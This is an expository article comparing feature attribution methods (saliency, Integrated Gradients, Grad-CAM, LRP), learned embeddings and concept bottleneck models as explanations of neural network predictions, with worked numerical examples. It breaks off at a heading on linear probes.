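# Feature attribution, learned embeddings and concept bottleneck models compared as explanations of neural networks

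## What counts as an explanation of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the general form of that arithmetic, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs match a large set of labeled examples. The trained network often works well but is very hard to interpret. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, notes that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which is too many for a person to follow.

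Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, look for a shorter substitute for a neural network's arithmetic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of the field, describes a good scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question that uses regularities in observations to compress them. For an image classifier, the question is usually "why this label?", which people interpret in different ways. Gradient-based attribution scores the parts of the input. Learned embeddings show how the network arranges its inputs internally. Concept bottleneck models route each prediction through properties that a person can name.

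### From pixels to class scores

A neural network is arranged in layers, each of which takes in a vector, or list of numbers, and passes a new vector to the next. Layers are made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give a sum of −2.0, which the S-shaped sigmoid function turns into about 0.12. Another common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so with a ReLU the same neuron would output 0.

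A color photograph enters the network as three brightness values for each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early example of such a network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. The remaining layers are fully connected, so every neuron receives the whole previous vector. The next-to-last vector has 4,096 numbers and the last has 1,000, one for each class.

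Those final numbers are the class scores, or logits. A logit can be any real number, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. To get probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Researchers who want to explain a prediction often prefer the logit to the probability because, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes change. If two species have logits of 2 and 1, the probability of the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If the second logit drops to 0 while the first stays at 2, that probability rises to about 0.88.

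The other piece of mathematics is the gradient, the vector of the logit's derivatives with respect to each input number. To estimate the derivative for one pixel, researchers can raise its brightness slightly and divide the change in the logit by the change in brightness. If an increase of 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, the ratio is 2. As the step shrinks toward zero, the ratio approaches the derivative. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the layers, without changing the pixels one at a time. In training, the same algorithm is used to work out how to change the weights. For an explanation, researchers hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels.

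A gradient describes a network's behavior only near one input. Close to the photograph, the logit behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights, but farther away it may behave differently. For example, with a ReLU, the neuron in the glossary's example outputs zero at and around its input, so its gradient there is zero, even though a large enough change to the inputs would make its output positive.

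### Three questions about one photograph

Suppose a network that tells 200 bird species apart receives a photograph of a red-winged blackbird on a reed and labels it correctly.

Gradient-based attribution is meant to show which parts of this photograph mattered. It gives every pixel a score that depends on the derivatives of the logit. Laid out as a picture, the scores form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which might mark the red shoulder patch or the reed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector that gives each input component's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline, which is a reference input such as an all-black image. Using the plain gradient as the score requires no baseline.

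An embedding is the vector the network uses to represent the photograph at some layer, usually a late one. Its individual numbers mean little to a reader, who can learn more from which other photographs have nearby vectors and along which directions the vectors differ. The blackbird's vector may be close to those of other blackbirds, unrelated birds with red patches, or pictures of marshes, and each arrangement would suggest something different about what the network learned in training.

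*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to distinguish species on 214 million images of living things. The labels gave names and taxonomic classifications but no physical traits, yet the embeddings of Darwin's finches line up by beak size. Differences within a species, such as those between sexes or life stages, lie roughly at right angles to the differences between species. The finches' arrangement is good evidence that the embeddings contain information about beaks, but it does not by itself show whether beak size led the model to its label for any one photograph.

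A concept bottleneck model is meant to make the explanation part of the model's own computation. It first predicts a set of attributes and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained such models to identify bird species, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. For the blackbird, the explanation might list a black body, a red wing patch and a cone-shaped bill. A user who doubts the list can set "red wing patch" to "no" and let the model predict again, which is called an intervention. The result shows how the model's prediction responds to that change. Koh and colleagues stress that they change the predicted value inside the model and make no claim about what would follow from changing the bird.

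Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the location of the evidence may not be enough to explain a prediction. In bird classification, which is also the survey's running example, a map that highlights the shoulder patch doesn't show whether the network relies on the patch's color, its shape, or the sharp edge between red and black. A concept can name the property. But a list of concepts gives no locations, so a model whose training photographs always paired red wings with reeds could output "red wing patch: yes" because of the reeds.

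### One prediction or a whole class, after training or by design

An explanation is local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the model's behavior over a class or a whole dataset. Simonyan and colleagues (2013) present one of each. Their saliency map is local because it applies to one image and one class. They also generated images by starting from a blank one and adjusting the pixels until the score for a chosen class was high. Such an image is a global explanation because it shows how the network represents the class, independent of any particular photograph.

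Attribution maps are local, meaning that each one explains the output for a single photograph. Embeddings are more global, because a photograph's position is meaningful only relative to many others. A concept bottleneck model is both local and global, because it predicts concepts for each photograph but uses the same step from concepts to species for all of them. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, that step is a single linear layer, so a reader can look up the weight of each attribute for each species. Because these explanations differ in scope, a researcher who wants to rank a map of one blackbird against a statement about blackbirds in general must first bring them to a common scope.

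The other distinction is between post hoc and built-in explanations. A post hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a trained model, while a built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation. Feature attribution is post hoc, and so is interpreting learned embeddings, even though the vectors are already part of the model. Concept bottleneck models are built-in, but they require someone to label the training data with concepts. Those concepts are then certain to have a place in the model, whereas a post hoc search for a concept can fail because the network never learned it, as Koh and colleagues note.

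The line between interpretable models and post hoc explanations is not firm. *Methods Overview* gives the example of linear regression, the textbook case of a model that needs no separate explanation. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which people usually class as a post hoc attribution. Concept bottleneck models also blur the line. Poeta and colleagues call models of this kind transparent "at least to some extent", a fair qualification because the part that turns pixels into concepts is an ordinary, opaque deep network.

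Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat built-in interpretability as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their precedent was attention weights, which in many language models set how strongly each word affects the processing of the others. Some researchers had taken these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

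### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers also call faithfulness "correctness" or "fidelity", though not always with quite the same meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. The system highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached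 those answers.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, using a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to detect the cross. An attribution map that marks the cross is faithful, but a user who expects to see a tumor will call it a bad map.

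Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from such considerations that human judgment of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. This seems right for unaided judgment, but studies with people are still useful, since an explanation that nobody can use is worth little, however faithful it is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional evaluation, which scores explanations by computation alone, from human-based evaluation, which measures what people can do with them, such as predict the model's next decision. Most work in machine learning relies on functional evaluation and assumes that a higher score means better understanding, an assumption that needs to be tested empirically.

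Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation that is shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. Reproducing the model's outputs is not enough to make an explanation faithful. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that a score for matching outputs does not ensure that the explanation matches the process behind them. If every red-winged blackbird in a collection sits on a reed, and no other bird does, then "there is a reed" predicts the network's label as well as "there is a red patch" does, though the network may depend on only one of them, or neither.

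### Why nobody knows the right answer

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) used four methods to explain a single positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes from medical measurements. The methods disagreed. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, but in favor of it under integrated gradients. Some of this disagreement may arise because the methods define "contribution" differently. But a user who has to choose between the explanations has no ground truth to check them against.

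A network's owner can inspect every weight and every intermediate number, but there is no agreed way to translate those numbers into statements about wings and reeds. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across models and tasks.

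The obvious tests of an attribution map have problems. One is to gray out the highest-scoring pixels in the blackbird photograph and check that the logit falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the logit may fall only because the altered photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test is to outline the bird and measure how much of the attribution lies inside. But a network may also use the surroundings. Domeniconi and colleagues observe that when a species appears in the training data only against trees, the network may base its label partly on the trees. So if the map marks the reed, either the map is wrong or the network relies on the reed, and the test cannot show which. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of had this weakness, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

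Part of the difficulty is that "the right answer" has two meanings, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish. It can mean whatever determines the true label, which an ornithologist can identify for a blackbird, or whatever influences the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to match the second, even when the model has learned to rely on something irrelevant, and no expert can identify it for a large network trained on real photographs.

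Researchers test explanations on small cases in which they know what a correct explanation should show. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They used the same backgrounds for all six classes of shape, so the background could not help a network guess the class. The networks classified about 99 percent of new pictures correctly, and the researchers took the pixels of the shape as the right answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds, in which a researcher can remove a wing or a beak without leaving a hole in the picture and record how much the model's output changes. The right answer then depends on the particular model, whereas in the *Where's Waldo?* pictures it is the same region of pixels for every model.

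Even on synthetic data, a model can reach high accuracy without relying on the feature its designers intended, as Baer and colleagues caution. For example, a network might recognize triangles by a single corner. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for attribution methods, concludes that synthetic data reliably establishes the right explanation only if the model is also built by hand, with weights set so that the explanation can be calculated. An attribution method's success on a hand-built network of a few neurons is weak evidence that it will work on a network trained on millions of photographs, although failure on the small network is stronger evidence against the method.

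Evidence about the three kinds of explanation ranges from certain but narrow to realistic but ambiguous. Mathematical proofs hold for every network that meets their assumptions. Researchers can also check an explanation against a known answer by using synthetic data, hand-built models or planted signals (cues deliberately added to training data). Measurements on real images are more realistic but lack a known answer. Other experiments compare different kinds of explanation directly, with or without human judges.

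## How gradients are turned into scores for inputs

Gradient-based attribution starts from an analogy with a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of pixels, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which plays the same role for images close to the one being explained. Most later methods fix some fault in this method.

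### The plain gradient

For a class c and a pixel i, the score is the size of the logit's derivative:

Mᵢ = |∂S_c/∂xᵢ|

A color pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value as the pixel's score. Computing the map takes one forward pass through the network, to get the logit, and one backward pass. A high score means that a small change in the brightness of one color in that pixel would change the logit a lot.

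Taking the absolute value removes the sign, which often helps with photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, which produces negative derivatives when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is bright on a dark background, although both pictures show a ball. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white on black. *SmoothGrad* also caps scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These choices can make two maps of the same gradient look quite different.

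A more basic problem is that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much the input contributed to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. A user who asks why the total is so high wants to know how much each investment contributed, and a user who asks why a network chose a label usually wants to know the same about its inputs.

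### Multiplying by the input

The obvious repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of the input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

Multiplying each gradient by its input gives $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example. For a deep network, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Computing it still takes one forward and one backward pass.

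Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A hard edge between black and white can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If the software stores black as 0, a black pixel always scores 0. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, the bird's black body would then be missing from the map, however much the network relied on it.

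Neither method copes with saturation, which happens when an output has stopped responding to a feature that raised it earlier. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-neuron example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and the input times the gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, and x, the only input, accounts for the whole increase. A bird classifier could behave the same way if a modest amount of red on the shoulder were enough to bring the logit close to its maximum. The redder the patch, the less a further change in redness would affect the logit, so the patch could vanish from the map because it was such strong evidence.

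### Averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps also tend to have high scores on scattered pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate too quickly to mean much at any single point. They tracked one pixel's derivatives while changing the whole image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal. Such changes are expected in a ReLU network, because the slope can jump whenever a neuron switches on or off.

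Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps changed little after about 50 noisy copies of the image. Each copy takes one forward and one backward pass.

In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they were judging how plausible the maps looked, and they acknowledged that the speckle in plain gradients might faithfully show what the network does. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps but still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

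The amount of speckle depends on the network's training as well as on the attribution method. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained classifiers on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the plain gradient became more concentrated on a few pixels, and its Gini index, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 percent, so the more concentrated map explained a different and less accurate network.

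Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input barely helps with saturation, because the copies stay close to the original. In the one-neuron example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 moves fewer than one copy in a hundred below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is only about 0.006.

### Adding up gradients along a path

To register what happened before the output went flat, a method has to look farther away. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages each derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the input component has moved:

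IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the point on the path is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

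This match is an instance of completeness, the rule that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the network's output at each point on the path. As α increases, every input component changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

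Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which equals F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks with ReLUs.

Software approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the one-neuron example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give about 0.993, if the software counts the slope at the bend as 0. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the user should add more points.

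Completeness also lets users express attributions as shares of a prediction. For one molecule that a chemistry network classified as active, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs −3 percent. However, completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so a rule that gave the entire difference to one arbitrary pixel would also satisfy it. Mathematicians have since proved other limits on complete methods.

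### The choice of baseline

The attributions depend on the baseline, sometimes drastically. Consider a made-up classifier with two inputs: the brightness p of the shoulder patch and the brightness b of the body. Its logit for "red-winged blackbird" is 3p − 2b, so a bright patch and a dark body both raise it. The photograph has p = 1 and b = 0, for a logit of 3. Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

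| Baseline | Score for patch | Score for body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gray (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a black baseline, all the credit goes to the bird's bright patch, which stands out against black, while with a white baseline it all goes to the dark body, which stands out against white. Only the baseline changes between rows. The classifier and the photograph stay the same, and every row satisfies completeness.

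Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. They add the second condition because someone could slightly alter a photograph of another object to bring its score for the class to zero, and traces of that object would then appear in the attributions. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros, even though no real word has that embedding.

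Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the map. Input times gradient has the same problem, because it implicitly uses a baseline of zero even though its formula doesn't include one. Ancona and colleagues trace the difficulty to the networks, which have no way to represent a missing pixel, since any value that stands for "missing" could also be the value of a real pixel.

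### Sharp maps and class-specific maps

Some methods change the backward pass. When ordinary backpropagation reaches a ReLU, it lets the signal through if the neuron was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also requires the returning signal to be positive, so it discards everything that would lower the score. It takes no more computation than a plain gradient and produces crisp outlines, but, as Springenberg and colleagues point out, the result is no longer the gradient of the network.

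The crispness of guided backpropagation's images turned out to be misleading. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same image for "cat" as for "dog". Explanations of the two labels should differ. Later tests with randomized weights gave further reason to doubt the method.

Selvaraju and colleagues went to the other end of the network. The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records where one filter responded. In the last such layer, the filters tend to respond to whole parts of objects, and the grid still preserves their position, which the fully connected layers after it lose. Grad-CAM weights each feature map A_k by the average of the logit's derivatives over the cells of that map, and then adds the maps up:

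α_k = average over all cells of ∂S_c/∂A_k

L = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose one filter responds to red patches, with a value of 4 in the cell over the bird's shoulder and a weight of 0.5 for "red-winged blackbird". Another filter responds to webbed feet, with a value of 3 in a cell near the bottom and a weight of −1. The shoulder scores 2 and the feet score −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and the maps were worse at locating the object without it. A Grad-CAM map therefore never shows evidence against the label.

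Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, because the derivatives stop at the last convolutional layer. Its drawback is that the map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. They also enlarged the map and multiplied it by the output of guided backpropagation, which brought out details such as a tiger cat's stripes. Only the broad location in the combined map is specific to the class, because the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes a cat from a dog.

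### Relevance propagation and the equivalences

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also alters the backward pass, but its purpose is to divide up the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score and hand it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. They call this requirement conservation. A neuron k with relevance R_k passes to each of its inputs i a share in proportion to what that input contributed to the neuron's sum:

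share of i = R_k × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ is the weight that connects it to the neuron. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 8 and −2, they receive relevances of 8 and −2. Other rules also conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues note that one could instead divide it in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which would give 4.8 and 1.2. Those shares also add up to 6, but the second input then appears to support the class even though it lowered the score.

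The proportional rule becomes unstable when the sum in the denominator is close to zero, so a common version adds a small number, ε, to that sum. DeepLIFT, a related method from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. At each activation function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturation example, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients but with a single backward pass.

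Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are both equivalent to multiplying the input, or its difference from the baseline, by a gradient in which another quantity replaces the slope of each activation function. In ε-LRP, that quantity is the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. On a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as input times gradient, provided that ε is negligible and each neuron's bias term is included in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues had proved this earlier. ε-LRP therefore has the same saturation fault, and agreement between the two methods on such a network is not independent confirmation of either.

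They also proved that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions map 0 to 0. On a linear model, all of these methods and Integrated Gradients (again with a zero baseline) give each feature a score equal to its weight times its value. Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output, gives the same scores. The scores in every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

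### One number for each pixel

Whichever formula is used, giving each input a score doesn't show how the network combines the inputs. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and the inputs are 1 and 3. Along the straight path from a baseline of zero, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full output of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the inputs could change, give each of them ½. Neither pair of scores shows that removing either input would reduce the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, consider the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective, and they acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network applies to them.

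An attribution map shows where the evidence for one class lies in one input. How much a user learns from this depends on what the parts of the input are. When Sundararajan and colleagues scored the words of questions put to a question-answering system, they found that the name "charles" was pushing a network toward expecting a yes-or-no answer. Locating the word was enough to reveal the mistake because a word is already something a person can name. Pixels can't be named in this way, so a map that marks the blackbird's shoulder doesn't show which property of the shoulder counted. It also doesn't show whether the shoulder would have counted without the black feathers around it.

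The pattern of scores sometimes suggests what the network is responding to. On a retinal photograph, Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to the rims of lesions and negative scores to their interiors. Sundararajan and colleagues inferred that the network was responding to the boundary, but another experiment would be needed to confirm this.

### Attribution on transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, but many image models and nearly all language models are now transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector. Each attention layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the image. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients need only derivatives, so they run on transformers unchanged. Bhusal and colleagues (2026) still count both among the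 most popular methods for image classifiers, but describe them as often noisy and unstable.

The proportional rule for relevance propagation covers only weighted sums, so attention needs new rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two solutions. Conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the vectors that they mix. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the computation of the weights. It covers more of the network but is not always more accurate. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares both methods with the effect of deleting one word at a time. On a set of movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Deleting single words is an imperfect standard, since it misses cases in which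 two words can substitute for each other.

Both kinds of rule may also fail to account for word order. Transformers receive each word's position as a separate signal, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves, on a simple task that depends only on position, that rules which ignore this signal cannot give a faithful explanation. It adds a rule for the missing relevance. Relevance propagation is also used to estimate which internal components of a language model matter for an output. *RelP* (2025) does this by replacing gradients with propagation coefficients, which takes less computation than Integrated Gradients.

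*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison of attribution methods on vision transformers. It tests 14 methods on 10 architectures and finds that no earlier method is reliable on all of them. In a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object, Grad-CAM did worse than a randomly placed point on EfficientViT, whose form of attention leaves no suitable grid of features at the end of the network. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights back through the layers, is undefined on models that restrict attention to small windows.

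Nishankar and colleagues found a less visible failure when they extended AttnLRP to architectures that progressively merge patches. The total relevance either fell to zero or grew to several times its proper size, yet the maps still located the object well. Their method, HiLRP, assigns one conserving rule to each of four basic operations. It kept the total within bounds on most of these architectures, though some hybrids with convolutional layers would need a further rule. HiLRP scored 0.97 on the pointing test with EfficientViT, against 0.55 for competing methods. That score is weak evidence, because they also found that on datasets of large, centered objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the picture passes the same test.

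## How learned embeddings are read

Attribution methods use a network's internal vectors only as steps between the pixels and the logit. Another approach is to study the vectors, or embeddings, at one layer directly. The network learns these embeddings during training, so no engineer decides what their numbers should mean. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until inputs that affect the output in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

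### Two family trees in six numbers

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives an early demonstration that is small enough to check by eye. It uses two family trees with identical structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Hinton wrote the trees as 104 facts, such as "Colin's father is James", using 12 relations. The network received a person and a relation and had to name the relative.

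Each of the 24 people had one input unit, which was on for that person and off for everyone else. Any two people were equally different in this code, so the input contained no information about which people were similar. The person units fed into a layer of only six units, whose activity levels formed the person's embedding. Relations had their own six-unit embedding, and later layers combined the two embeddings into an answer.

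Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit at its start:

change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂x × y

Here E is the error, x is the total input to the receiving unit, y is the activity of the sending unit and ε is a small step size. Because y is zero for all but one of the 24 people, a fact about Colin changes only Colin's vector. His sister Charlotte has the same father, mother, uncles and aunts, so training on those facts moves her vector in much the same direction as his. Even the facts about siblings need not separate their vectors, because Colin has only a sister and Charlotte only a brother, so the relation is enough to tell their answers apart.

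After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton examined the weights. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that none of these features is explicit in the input or the output. Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had a vector very similar to that of the Italian in the same position. Colin and his counterpart Alfonso have no relatives in common, but the path from person to relative is the same in both trees, so the same later weights could be used for both.

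None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton's likely explanation is that every relation on his list already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is always a woman, for example, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. Including "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode sex. An embedding can therefore lack an obvious property because the task didn't require it.

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right the first time and three the second. In every test case he displayed, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other tree, as expected if the two have similar vectors. The units were readable partly because Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large. Even so, he described the meaning of only three of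 the six units.

In an image classifier, no photograph has weights of its own, but the pressure on its embedding is similar. Suppose the last layer computes each class's logit from the embedding a as w_c·a + b_c. The usual training loss L is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient is

∂L/∂a = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − w_correct

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the current class probabilities. A downhill step moves the embedding toward the weight vector of the correct class and away from the weighted average of all the class vectors. Every blackbird photograph gets a push toward the same vector, whether the bird is on a reed or a wire. But training can move an embedding only by changing weights that all photographs share. Photographs that resemble each other in earlier layers tend to move together, even if all they have in common is a marsh.

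### Neighbors and projections

The simplest way to read an embedding is to list the inputs with the nearest vectors. This requires no labels or concepts, but it does require a measure of nearness. A common choice is cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The choice between straight-line distance and cosine similarity can change which photographs count as most similar. Suppose three photographs have the vectors (1, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The third is closer to the first by straight-line distance (1, compared with 2.83 for the second), but the second is closer by cosine similarity (1, compared with 0.71 for the third).

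The reader also has to guess what the listed neighbors have in common. For the blackbird, it could be the red patch or the reed.

To see many vectors at once, researchers project them onto a plane. Principal component analysis uses the two perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, so differences along the other directions disappear. A plot of Hinton's units 2 and 6 alone would put Colin almost on top of Alfonso, because they differ mainly in unit 1.

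A projection can also show groups that do not exist in the original vectors. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Hinton's 24 input vectors are all the same distance apart, so any flat picture of them must show some pairs as closer than others. Even the best two directions capture only 2/23, or about 9 percent, of the variation among them.

Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE are designed to keep close neighbors close, but they distort longer distances. The sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot and the gaps between them are therefore unreliable, and changing the settings can split a cluster or merge two. A cluster in such a plot is a reason to measure distances in the original space.

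### Linear probes

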